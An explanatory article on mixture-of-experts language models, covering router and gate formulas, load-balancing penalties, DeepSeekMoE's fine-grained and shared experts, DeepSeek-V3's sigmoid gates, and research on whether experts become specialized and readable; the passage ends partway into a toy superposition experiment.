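# Fine-grained and shared experts in mixture-of-experts models: do they make experts more specialized and readable?

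## Experts, routers and the meanings of specialization

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many small neural networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a learned component called the router chooses a few experts to use. Developers can therefore add parameters without a matching rise in computation. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares an MoE model of this size with an ordinary model that has the same number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The MoE model matched the ordinary model's final performance after training on about a third of the tokens, and in about half the time.

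The router and experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are trained together to predict the next token. Developers do not assign subjects to the experts, so nothing guarantees that one will handle medicine and another French grammar, as the word "expert" might suggest. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024), a January 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, claimed that two changes make experts much more specialized: using many small experts instead of a few large ones, and adding shared experts that process every token. Testing that claim requires knowing how an MoE layer works, and also what "specialized" means, which is less obvious than it looks.

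### The block that experts replace

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

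Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take in the "river" three words earlier. Feed-forward blocks work on each token's vector in isolation. A feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, which stretches it to a longer list (typically four times as long), applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix, which shrinks the list back to its original length:

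$$\mathrm{FFN}(u) = W_2\, f(W_1 u)$$

The entries of the long middle list are the block's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the formula as a kind of memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text so far, and the matching column of the second holds what the block adds to the stream when that pattern appears, which often makes particular next words more likely. One neuron in the model they studied responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another, in a higher layer, to text ending in a range of times. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in that model only 10–50% of a block's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. A model could therefore save a lot of computation if it could skip the parts that a token does not need.

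### One token's path through an MoE layer

An MoE layer puts *N* feed-forward blocks where an ordinary layer has one. Suppose token *t* leaves the attention layer with the vector $u_t$. The router holds one learned vector $e_i$ for each expert, and it multiplies $u_t$ with each of them to get *N* raw scores. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that all of them are positive and sum to one. The result for expert *i* is the token's affinity for that expert, $s_{i,t}$. The router keeps the *K* largest affinities and sets the others to zero, which gives the gates $g_{i,t}$. Only the *K* experts with a non-zero gate run at all. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by its gate, sums the products, and adds the sum to the residual stream. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, leaving out the index for the layer:

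$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + u_t$$

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } s_{i,t} \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest affinities of token } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$s_{i,t} = \mathrm{Softmax}_i\left(u_t^{\top} e_i\right)$$

For example, if four experts have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them affinities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *K* is 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's, and does not compute the outputs of the other two. The gates in this formula need not sum to one, but some models rescale them so that they do.

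Multiplying by the gate also lets gradient descent train the router. The training signal cannot pass through the choice of the top *K*, which is all-or-nothing, but it can reach the router through the gate, which varies smoothly with the router's vectors.

Designs differ mostly in the number of experts per layer (*N*) and the number each token is sent to (*K*). The MoE models that DeepSeekMoE was designed to improve on often had 8 or 16 experts per layer and sent each token to one or two of them. OLMoE has 64 and uses 8, an activation ratio (*K* divided by *N*) of one-eighth. In all of these models, the router selects experts separately for each token at every MoE layer, so neighbouring words in a sentence may go to different experts.

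### Why training pushes towards equal use

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more, while the rest barely train. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this in a model they trained without any correction. In its first MoE layer, every token initially went to a single expert, and later a second expert received a share. The others remained what the paper calls "dead weights", taking up memory and doing almost nothing.

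Hardware is another reason to distribute tokens evenly among experts. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and one overloaded chip delays the rest. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), an influential MoE design with *K* = 1, each expert has a fixed number of slots per batch. Tokens that arrive after their expert's slots are full skip the layer and continue on the residual stream unchanged.

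The usual remedy is a penalty, which developers add to the training loss. For a batch of *T* tokens it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{N}{KT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(\text{token } t \text{ selects expert } i), \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, scaled so that 1 means a fair share, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives the expert over the batch. When routing is perfectly even, every $f_i$ equals 1 and the penalty is α. If *K* is 1 and the router sends all tokens to one of four experts with near-certainty, that expert's $f_i$ is 4, its $P_i$ is close to 1, and the penalty rises to almost 4α. The counts in $f_i$ change in jumps and have no gradient, so the penalty acts only through $P_i$, and it pushes down each expert's probability in proportion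 to the tokens that the expert already gets. *Switch Transformers* tested values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which was large enough to even out the load but small enough not to overwhelm the main objective. OLMoE uses the same value.

The penalty depends on counts and probabilities, not on what the text is about. Suppose a third of a batch is computer code. In a layer with 64 experts and 8 active per token, a fair share is 12.5% of the tokens. An expert that took all the code would far exceed that share, and the penalty would push some of the code to other experts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this pressure may keep experts from specializing in particular kinds of text, though its strength depends on the set of tokens over which the developer asks for balance. They still kept the penalty because the model trained without it had a higher loss after only a few billion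 tokens.

### Three things that go by the name of specialization

Dai and colleagues define specialization as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". This definition combines two properties, since overlap depends on how an expert compares with the others and focus depends on what that expert contains. Much of the evidence measures a third property, which is how the router distributes tokens among experts. It is better to use a separate word for each of the three.

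*Routing selectivity* is how much the mix of tokens sent to an expert differs from the layer's average mix. Muennighoff and colleagues measure it as the fraction of tokens from one source, such as scientific papers, that goes to a given expert; with 8 of 64 experts active, uniform routing would send 12.5% to each. They also compute this fraction for individual vocabulary items. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares an expert's whole mix of tokens with the layer's, on a scale from 0 (identical) towards 1. It then compares the result with that of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random, because an expert that receives few tokens can look selective by chance.

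*Irreplaceability* is how much removing an expert or swapping it for another raises the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Selectivity is a poor guide to irreplaceability. Herbst and colleagues point out that being selected by the router gives an expert only the "opportunity" to process a token, and the expert may then write a vector close to zero. They therefore look at the size of the update that reaches the residual stream, which is the gate times the length of the expert's output. But even if the update is large, another expert might have supplied it just as well.

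Papers do not always distinguish between what text an expert receives and whether its knowledge is unique. Muennighoff and colleagues found that some OLMoE experts have strong preferences for certain sources, and they take this as a sign that the experts' knowledge overlaps little. Removing an expert does not hurt the model's performance on a kind of text the expert never receives, but an expert that receives nearly all of one kind may still have a near-duplicate, so a strong preference does not show that its knowledge is unique.

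*Readability* is how well a short description in ordinary language predicts when an expert is used and what it does. Researchers have automated testing this with two language models. The first writes a description based on passages on which the expert was active, and the second uses that description to predict which new passages the expert was active on. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of selected passages on which the expert was active) with recall (the share of passages on which the expert was active that were selected) and is 1 when both are perfect.

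A hypothetical layer with four experts shows that these properties need not occur together. The router sends each token to one expert. A sample of 1,200 tokens contains 400 from sports reports, 400 from political reports, and 100 each from recipes, chess books, contracts and computer code. In each category, a quarter of the tokens are punctuation marks. The load is perfectly balanced, so each expert receives 300 tokens.

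| Expert | What it receives | Selectivity by subject | Rise in loss if removed | F1 of the best description naming one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All words in sports reports | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B | All words in political reports | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| C | All words in recipes, chess books, contracts and code | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | All punctuation, whatever the subject | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

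Selectivity in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between an expert's subject shares and those of the whole sample. A, B and C have the same selectivity. A and B are easy to describe, but removing either one alone would barely raise the loss, because in this invented layer both have learned the same newspaper English and each can replace the other. Removing both would raise the loss sharply, so tests that remove one expert at a time can miss knowledge that two experts share. C is the hardest to replace and the hardest to describe. Every token that fits the description "words in recipes" goes to C, but those tokens are only a quarter of the ones C receives, so the description has an F1 of 0.40. A description that listed all four of C's subjects would score 1.00, but an expert with forty subjects would need a long list.

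Expert D processes only punctuation, but its mix of subjects is identical to the layer's, so its selectivity is zero when tokens are sorted by subject. When the same tokens are sorted into words and punctuation, its selectivity is 0.75. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong categories.

### Mixed units, and why experts look promising

Individual neurons can resemble Expert C. A unit of a network is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The memory study by Geva and colleagues contains an early sign of polysemantic neurons. For each of 160 neurons, annotators read the 25 text fragments that activated it most strongly and noted every pattern that recurred in at least three fragments. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

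Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used small networks and artificial data to show that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This works when each concept is rarely present, but concepts that share dimensions interfere with one another when they occur together. Superposition is a way of storing concepts that would produce polysemanticity, which is a property observed in a unit. People often treat the two words as synonyms, which the forum essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* disputes.

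Both ideas also apply to whole experts, but Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, distinguish the neurons inside an expert from the router's decision to use it. Each neuron in an expert might respond to a single concept even if the router sends the expert unrelated material. They describe one expert in a released model that was active on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on spices and herbs.

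Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks work inside, still hope that experts can be readable units, because a layer has far fewer experts than neurons and the router sends each expert only some of the inputs. Sparse routing might also make superposition, where the same neurons represent several unrelated features, less likely. Researchers could then label whole experts instead of using a lot of compute to train extra networks that separate those features.

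The claim made for DeepSeekMoE involves three separate questions. Do small experts and shared experts make the model better at its task? Do they make each expert harder to replace? Do they make it easier for a person to describe what an expert does?

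## How DeepSeekMoE splits and shares experts

DeepSeekMoE's two changes are meant to fix two faults that Dai and colleagues saw in earlier MoE models with 8 or 16 large experts per layer. They call the first knowledge hybridity. With so few experts, each one is likely to receive tokens on many topics, so it must store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters, and a single token can rarely use all of it at once. The second is knowledge redundancy. Tokens sent to different experts may need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar, so each expert learns its own copy.

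DeepSeekMoE splits its experts into many small ones to reduce hybridity, which affects how readable an expert is. It also makes some experts process every token to reduce redundancy, which affects whether other experts can replace a given one. Dai and colleagues tested for redundancy by disabling experts, but they inferred hybridity from the small number of experts in conventional models and did not measure how many topics an expert handles.

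### Splitting at a fixed budget

An MoE layer has a budget for the parameters it stores and another for the parameters it uses on each token. Fine-grained segmentation, the paper's name for splitting, changes neither. It starts from a conventional layer with *N* experts, each as large as an ordinary feed-forward block, of which *K* are active. The size of a feed-forward block is proportional to its number of neurons, so dividing each expert's neurons into *m* equal groups produces *m* experts of 1/*m* the size. The layer now has *mN* experts and can activate *mK* of them for the same computation. Counted in ordinary feed-forward blocks, the budgets are

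$$\text{stored: } mN \cdot \tfrac{1}{m} = N, \qquad \text{active: } mK \cdot \tfrac{1}{m} = K$$

The output of a feed-forward block is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so four quarter-size experts that always run together can produce exactly the same output as the original expert, once the gates are rescaled. Splitting also lets the router choose each small expert separately. To process the word "beurre" in a French recipe, a layer with two large active experts needs a pair that covers French grammar, cooking and anything else that helps to predict the next word, while a layer with eight small active experts could use a different expert for each.

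Dai and colleagues express this flexibility as a number of combinations. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has

$$\binom{16}{2} = 120$$

possible choices. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has

$$\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$$

choices, about 37 million times as many. This is only an upper limit on how varied the routing can be. The router may use a small fraction of these combinations, and a combination of eight experts can just as well consist of eight experts that each mix unrelated topics.

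Splitting the experts does not change the activation ratio, since 2/16 and 8/64 are both one-eighth. If the load is even, each small expert still processes one token in eight, as each large expert did, but with a quarter of the capacity. Splitting therefore does not reduce hybridity by sending fewer tokens to each expert. However, the four pieces of an original expert can each receive a different eighth of the tokens. If small experts do become more focused, one way could be that each learns a single aspect of many tokens, such as French verb endings in texts on any subject. Such an expert would have low selectivity when researchers sort tokens by subject, like the punctuation expert in the hypothetical layer described earlier.

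Splitting experts adds few parameters, because the router needs only one more vector for each additional expert. In DeepSeekMoE 2B, the paper's smallest model, going from 16 to 64 experts adds 48 vectors of 1,280 numbers to each layer, or about 0.03% of the layer's expert parameters. Hardware efficiency limits splitting more, since very small experts can make computation less efficient. Dai and colleagues gave this reason for not going below quarter-size experts in their 16B model, though they expected larger models to be able to use finer splits.

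### Making some experts shared

The other change runs *K<sub>s</sub>* of the *mN* small experts on every token, bypassing the router. To keep the computation constant, the router picks *K<sub>s</sub>* fewer experts than before, choosing *mK* − *K<sub>s</sub>* of the remaining *mN* − *K<sub>s</sub>*. Dai and colleagues expected the shared experts to learn common knowledge, which would free the routed experts to specialize more.

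Sharing an expert could remove duplicated knowledge. Suppose every token needs the same common knowledge, which would fill a quarter of a large expert. In a layer with 16 large experts, two active per token and an even load, each expert processes an eighth of the tokens. At least eight experts must then hold a copy, and the copies take up an eighth of the layer's expert parameters. Splitting the experts does not reduce the number of copies, because each small expert also processes an eighth of the tokens, but each copy can then occupy its own small expert instead of part of a large one. A single shared expert processes every token, so one copy would be enough.

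Real knowledge does not divide this neatly into common and specialized parts. The training loss also has no term that rewards a shared expert for learning common knowledge or penalizes routed experts for keeping copies of it. Sharing makes duplication unnecessary, but experiments are needed to show whether training removes it.

The table follows one layer through both changes, with *m* = 4 and *K<sub>s</sub>* = 1. These are the settings of DeepSeekMoE 2B.

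| Layer | Shared experts | Routed experts | Active routed experts | Activation ratio | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 16 | 2 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 120 |
| Split into quarters | 0 | 64 | 8 | 8/64 = 0.125 | 4,426,165,368 |
| Split, with one expert shared | 1 | 63 | 7 | 7/63 ≈ 0.111 | 553,270,671 |

All three layers store 16 ordinary blocks' worth of parameters and use two blocks' worth per token. Sharing one expert lowers the activation ratio only slightly, but it removes seven-eighths of the combinations because the router picks one fewer expert. If having more combinations made experts specialize, sharing would work against splitting. The only argument for sharing is therefore that it reduces redundancy among experts.

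Shared experts process every token, so several of them are equivalent to one wider feed-forward block. A DeepSeekMoE layer therefore amounts to a small ordinary feed-forward block alongside an MoE layer. A shared expert's routing selectivity is always zero, and predicting when it is active is trivial, so a useful description would have to explain what it adds to the residual stream.

Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of the shared expert to *DeepSpeed-MoE* (Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues, 2022), but say that the earlier work had an engineering motive while theirs was algorithmic. Rajbhandari and colleagues, at Microsoft, observed that using two experts per token improves a model but doubles the data that chips must exchange. They therefore proposed Residual-MoE, in which every token passes through one fixed feed-forward block and one expert chosen by the router, and the layer adds the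 two outputs. They thought of the chosen expert as correcting the fixed block's errors.

They compared this design with ordinary two-expert routing in a model with 32 experts per MoE layer, built on a 350-million-parameter base. Residual-MoE, with its fixed expert, reached about the same validation loss and trained more than 10% faster because it needed less communication. The test used full-sized experts and did not measure redundancy.

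According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review in Chinese, DeepSeek-V2 computes its shared experts while the chips exchange data for the routed ones, so the chips spend less time waiting. Developers may therefore have good reason to include shared experts even if doing so doesn't make the experts more specialized.

### The formula and its unequal weights

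With both changes in place, the layer computes

$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{mN} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + u_t$$

$$g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } s_{i,t} \text{ is among the } mK - K_s \text{ largest affinities of the routed experts} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The affinities come from the same softmax as in a conventional layer, but only over the routed experts. The first sum covers the shared experts and the second the routed ones. In the DeepSeekMoE paper the second sum starts at *K* + 1, which is a misprint for *K<sub>s</sub>* + 1. In the 2B model *K* is 2 and *K<sub>s</sub>* is 1, so the printed version would leave out expert 2, even though the router can select it. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, give the correct starting point.

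The shared experts have no gate in this formula, so their outputs enter at full weight. The gates scale the routed experts' outputs, and the affinities of all the routed experts sum to 1. In the 2B model, the seven active routed experts therefore have a combined weight of at most 1, or an average of at most 1/7 each. Their combined weight can be much lower. If all 63 routed experts had equal affinities, each affinity would be 1/63, or about 0.016, and the seven active experts would have a combined weight of 7/63, or about 0.11, compared with 1 for the shared expert. This case is only an illustration, since a trained router usually gives some experts higher affinities than others.

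These weights are not a direct measure of how much each expert contributes. Training can compensate for a small gate by enlarging the expert's output. The imbalance may still affect training. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) argues that when routed outputs are much weaker than shared ones, the optimizer neglects the routed experts. It proposes multiplying the routed sum by a constant *M* that makes the two parts equally strong. If all expert outputs have a variance of 1 and are independent of one another, the shared part has a variance equal to the number of shared experts, and the routed part has a variance equal to the sum of the squared gates. This gives

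$$M \approx \sqrt{\frac{K_s}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j g_{j,t}^2\right]}}$$

where the sum runs over the active routed experts. For a model with one shared expert and four active routed experts, whose gates come from a different function, the sigmoid, the paper's simulation gives an *M* of about 2.0. It calls the factor crucial for stable training. In the uniform case for DeepSeekMoE 2B, the squared gates sum to 7/63², and *M* would be about 24.

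Unequal weights also make it harder to interpret the test in which Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert and activated one more routed expert in its place. The replacement uses the same amount of compute, but the model multiplies its output by a gate value that may be very small.

### How DeepSeek-V3 changed the gates

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, kept softmax gates, as Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, note. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, replaced them. In the formulas of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the shared expert still has no gate, but the affinity of each routed expert comes from a sigmoid function, and the layer then divides the selected affinities by their total:

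$$s_{i,t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_t^{\top} e_i}}, \qquad g_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} s_{j,t}} \quad \text{for } i \in S_t$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of routed experts selected for token *t*, and the gates of all other routed experts are zero. The sigmoid maps each expert's raw score to a number between 0 and 1 independently, whereas in a softmax, raising one expert's score lowers the affinities of all the others. V3 also adds a bias to each affinity when selecting experts, to balance the load, but does not use the bias to compute the gates.

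In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the two active experts had softmax gates of 0.64 and 0.24, a total of 0.88. Their sigmoid affinities are about 0.88 and 0.73, and dividing each by their sum gives gates of 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing the softmax gates by their sum would give 0.73 and 0.27, so in this example the sigmoid also makes the weights more even. In V3 the gates always sum to one, so the routed experts' combined weight no longer falls when the router spreads its scores over many experts.

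The released model also uses a factor that these formulas omit. Modular's *pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3 modulev3*, a documentation page for software that runs the model, lists a routed scaling factor of 2.5. A Hugging Face configuration file for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model built on V3, has the same value. With this factor, the eight active routed experts have a combined weight of 2.5, or about 0.31 each on average, compared with 1 for the shared expert. The variance rule described above would give a factor of 2.8 for eight equal gates and somewhat less for unequal ones. By that rule, a factor of 2.5 makes the routed experts together roughly as strong as the shared expert.

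Nguyen and colleagues also offer a statistical argument for normalized sigmoid gates. In a simplified version of the layer, they study how fast the estimated experts approach the true ones as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. For routed experts that are small feed-forward networks, the error under softmax gates shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. With normalized sigmoid gates, it shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> in one of the two parameter settings they consider, and no faster than with softmax gates in the other. In the favourable setting, halving the error takes 4 times as much data instead of 16 times. The result does not establish whether the experts become more specialized.

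### The configurations up to V3

Dai and colleagues trained DeepSeekMoE at three sizes. They trained the 2B model on 100 billion tokens and used it for controlled comparisons with other designs. They trained the 16B model on 2 trillion tokens and released it publicly. The 145B model was trained on 245 billion tokens in a preliminary run. The table gives expert size relative to an ordinary feed-forward block.

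| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Shared experts | Routed experts | Active routed experts | Activation ratio | Expert size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 2B | 2.0B | 0.3B | 1 | 63 | 7 | 0.111 | 1/4 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 16.4B | 2.8B | 2 | 64 | 6 | 0.094 | 1/4 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 144.6B | 22.2B | 4 | 128 | 12 | 0.094 | 1/8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 1 | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 1/9 |

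Only the 2B model follows the fixed-budget recipe exactly. The 16B model has 64 routed experts plus two shared ones, so each MoE layer has as many parameters as 16.5 ordinary feed-forward blocks instead of 16. Its first layer keeps an ordinary feed-forward block because the load across experts was especially slow to balance there. Both larger DeepSeekMoE models have one shared expert for every three active routed experts. Dai and colleagues chose this ratio after versions of the 2B model with one, two and four shared experts performed almost equally well.

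DeepSeek-V2 scaled the architecture up to 236 billion parameters, with 21 billion active per token, according to a table in *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It also restricted each token's experts to a few devices, which limits how much data the devices have to exchange.

V3 went back to a single shared expert. Each token uses that expert and eight routed ones, and each expert has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 18,432. The ordinary blocks in the first three layers are the same size, so a token passes through the same number of neurons in every layer. The shared expert accounts for a ninth of the expert computation per token, compared with a quarter in the 16B model.

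V3 activates 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, which allows about 410 trillion combinations in principle. The model spreads the experts over eight groups of chips, called nodes, and sends each token to at most four nodes, which leaves about 72 trillion. The change in activation ratio is more important. Under an even load, each routed expert in V3 processes 1/32 of tokens, or about 3%, compared with 11% in the 2B model. Splitting alone would have left that share unchanged. V3's experts also differ from those of older models in size, gates and load balancing, so if they turn out to be more specialized, we can't conclude from this comparison that small experts are the reason.

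## Theoretical reasons to expect single-purpose or mixed experts

The simplest reason to expect small experts to be single-purpose is that each has less room for unrelated knowledge than a large one, and a layer with many experts has more places to put each kind of knowledge. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give a more precise argument based on superposition. An ordinary feed-forward block runs all its neurons on every token, so a neuron reserved for one rare concept would waste computation nearly all the time. Training therefore favours neurons that several rare concepts share. An MoE layer can avoid most of this waste by putting the reserved neuron in an expert that runs only when it is relevant to the token.

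They also describe an extreme case in which no expert needs superposition. Suppose that at most *a* of *n* concepts are present at once, and that each expert has room for *a* concepts. A designer could then build one expert for every set of *a* concepts and a router that picks the matching expert. With 20 concepts and at most two present, this takes 190 experts. With 100 concepts and at most five present, it takes about 75 million, compared with the 256 routed experts per layer in DeepSeek-V3.

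### More topics than experts

Lasy and colleagues' first argument for mixed experts is that text contains far more fine-grained categories than any layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. These categories, which they call micro-domains, may be grammatical constructions, patterns of reasoning, or narrow subjects such as anatomy.

If there are 10,000 of these categories, or topics, and the router sends each topic to one expert, a layer with 16 experts has an average of 625 topics per expert, and a layer with 256 experts has about 39. A layer would need 10,000 experts to have one topic per expert.

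Splitting experts into smaller ones reduces the number of topics each expert handles, but it reduces each expert's capacity by the same factor. If 16 experts handle 625 topics each, splitting them into 256 experts of one-sixteenth the size leaves about 39 topics per expert, so the capacity per topic is unchanged.

The assumption of one expert per topic is also unrealistic when several experts process each token. If each of the 10,000 topics always uses a fixed set of *K* of the *N* experts, an expert serves 10,000 × *K*/*N* topics on average. That is 1,250 topics whether 2 of 16, 8 of 64 or 32 of 256 experts are active, because splitting experts does not change the fraction that are active. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 8/256, it is about 313. By this estimate, sparser routing reduces the number of topics per expert but splitting does not, although a smaller expert might handle only one aspect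 of each topic.

A long list of topics does not make an expert hard to describe. An expert's 39 topics could be anatomy, diseases, surgical procedures and 36 other branches of medicine, and "medical text" would then be a good description. Lasy and colleagues therefore distinguish two hypotheses about why MoE models work well:

- The *domain specialization hypothesis* holds that each expert takes similar topics, which together form a coherent domain. It predicts that a single concept can explain when the router uses an expert.
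- The *superposed specialization hypothesis* holds that each expert takes a collection of unrelated topics. It predicts that only a list of several concepts can explain when the router uses an expert.

The two hypotheses differ only when topics outnumber experts, because with equal numbers both allow one topic per expert. If the superposed hypothesis is right, splitting experts could shorten each expert's list of topics without making any list coherent. Lasy and colleagues' own test on two released models favours the superposed hypothesis.

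### Why unlike topics might share an expert

Their main argument for the superposed hypothesis concerns interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* contains the smallest example, in which a network stores two concepts in one number. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the concepts in an input, with zero meaning that a concept is absent. The network stores

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

and reads a positive *h* as the first concept and a negative *h* as the second. This works perfectly as long as only one is present. If both are present at full strength, *h* is zero and the network loses both. Two independent concepts that each appear in 10% of inputs collide in 1% of them. If each appears in 1% of inputs, they collide in only 0.01%. Concepts that never appear together never collide, however common each of them is.

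Lasy and colleagues extend this reasoning to experts. The expert mentioned earlier was active on both spices and C preprocessor directives. Hardly any token involves both, so the expert could use the same neurons for two separate computations and apply whichever one fits the token. Spices and cooking methods occur together more often, so an expert that handled both would suffer more interference. Training would then favor routing unlike topics to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues argue that load balancing over small batches has the same effect.

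The interference argument is plausible, but it omits the benefits of putting related topics in the same expert. An expert that handled both anatomy and surgery could store their shared vocabulary and facts once, while separate experts would each need a copy, which is the redundancy that Dai and colleagues wanted to remove. The router may also send similar topics to the same expert, because a linear map tends to give similar vectors similar scores. An expert processes one token's vector at a time, so two concepts interfere only if both are present in the same vector. Two subjects can appear throughout a document but seldom in the same vector. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

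### Meaning in combinations of experts

Both hypotheses describe experts one at a time. When several experts process each token, the topic may be clear from the set of active experts even if no single member reveals it. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two for each token. There are six possible pairs, and the router could use one for each of six topics:

| Active pair | Topic |
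|---|---|
| A and B | Cooking |
| A and C | Chess |
| A and D | Contracts |
| B and C | Medicine |
| B and D | Computer code |
| C and D | Sport |

Every expert serves three unrelated topics. If the topics are equally common, the description "cooking" for Expert A has a precision of 1 but a recall of only one-third, so its F1 is 0.5. No single-topic description scores higher for any of the four experts. However, each pair of experts identifies its topic exactly, with an F1 of 1. A researcher who examined experts one at a time would call them all mixed and miss this pairwise code.

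Experts that work together can also be readable on their own. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025), in *The power of fine-grained experts*, imagine a model that answers questions on three subjects in three languages. If one expert is active per token, the model needs nine experts, one for each subject in each language, but if two are active, it needs only six, three for subjects and three for languages. A label such as "biology" or "French" would then describe each expert well.

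Their main result is a theorem about what extra combinations make possible. It compares a layer that activates *K* of *N* experts with one that activates *K*′ of *N*′ and has the same number of active parameters. If the second layer has sufficiently fewer combinations, meaning

$$\binom{N'}{K'} < c\binom{N}{K}^{0.99}$$

for some constant *c*, then the first layer can compute a function *f* that the second cannot approximate well. Whatever function *f*′ the second layer computes, its average squared error is at least a fixed fraction of the average squared size of *f*:

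$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f'(x)\rVert^2 > c\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

DeepSeek-V3 has 8 active experts out of 256 in a layer. The theorem suggests that a layer with one active expert per token would need on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> experts to match this layer. The theorem's constant is unknown, so Boix-Adsera and Rigollet offer this figure only as a heuristic.

In the proof's simplest case, each expert outputs its own fixed, random vector, and different sets of experts produce sufficiently different sums. No expert means anything by itself. The theorem is therefore a good argument that splitting experts lets a layer compute more, but it gives no reason to expect individual experts to be readable. It also concerns functions that a layer could compute, which training may not find.

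Combinations can also form across layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed each token's top-scoring expert through nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They found that single experts were polysemantic, but tokens that shared the whole path tended to have related meanings. The tokens on one path included "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise reports paths that mostly carried punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said".

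These groups are coherent partly because they are so narrow. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than the roughly 10 million tokens Ye and colleagues sampled. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* gives an entropy of 22.2 bits for ordinary routing in a 24-layer network, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths in a sample of roughly 7 million tokens. A path may well have a single meaning, but nobody could read millions of labels, so a person who wants a short account of a layer still needs something simpler.

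### Superposition in a toy MoE model

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the case for single-purpose experts on small networks. They adapted the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each artificial concept, or feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The ordinary version compresses the list to *m* hidden dimensions with a matrix *W* and reconstructs it with the same matrix:

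$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the MoE version, each of *E* experts has its own matrix and its own *b*. A softmax router picks *k* experts, and the output is the sum of their reconstructions, weighted by the gates. Training minimizes the reconstruction error.

Each column of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature. Its squared length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not, so the sum of these squared lengths, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by *m* gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. For an MoE model the measure is

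$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

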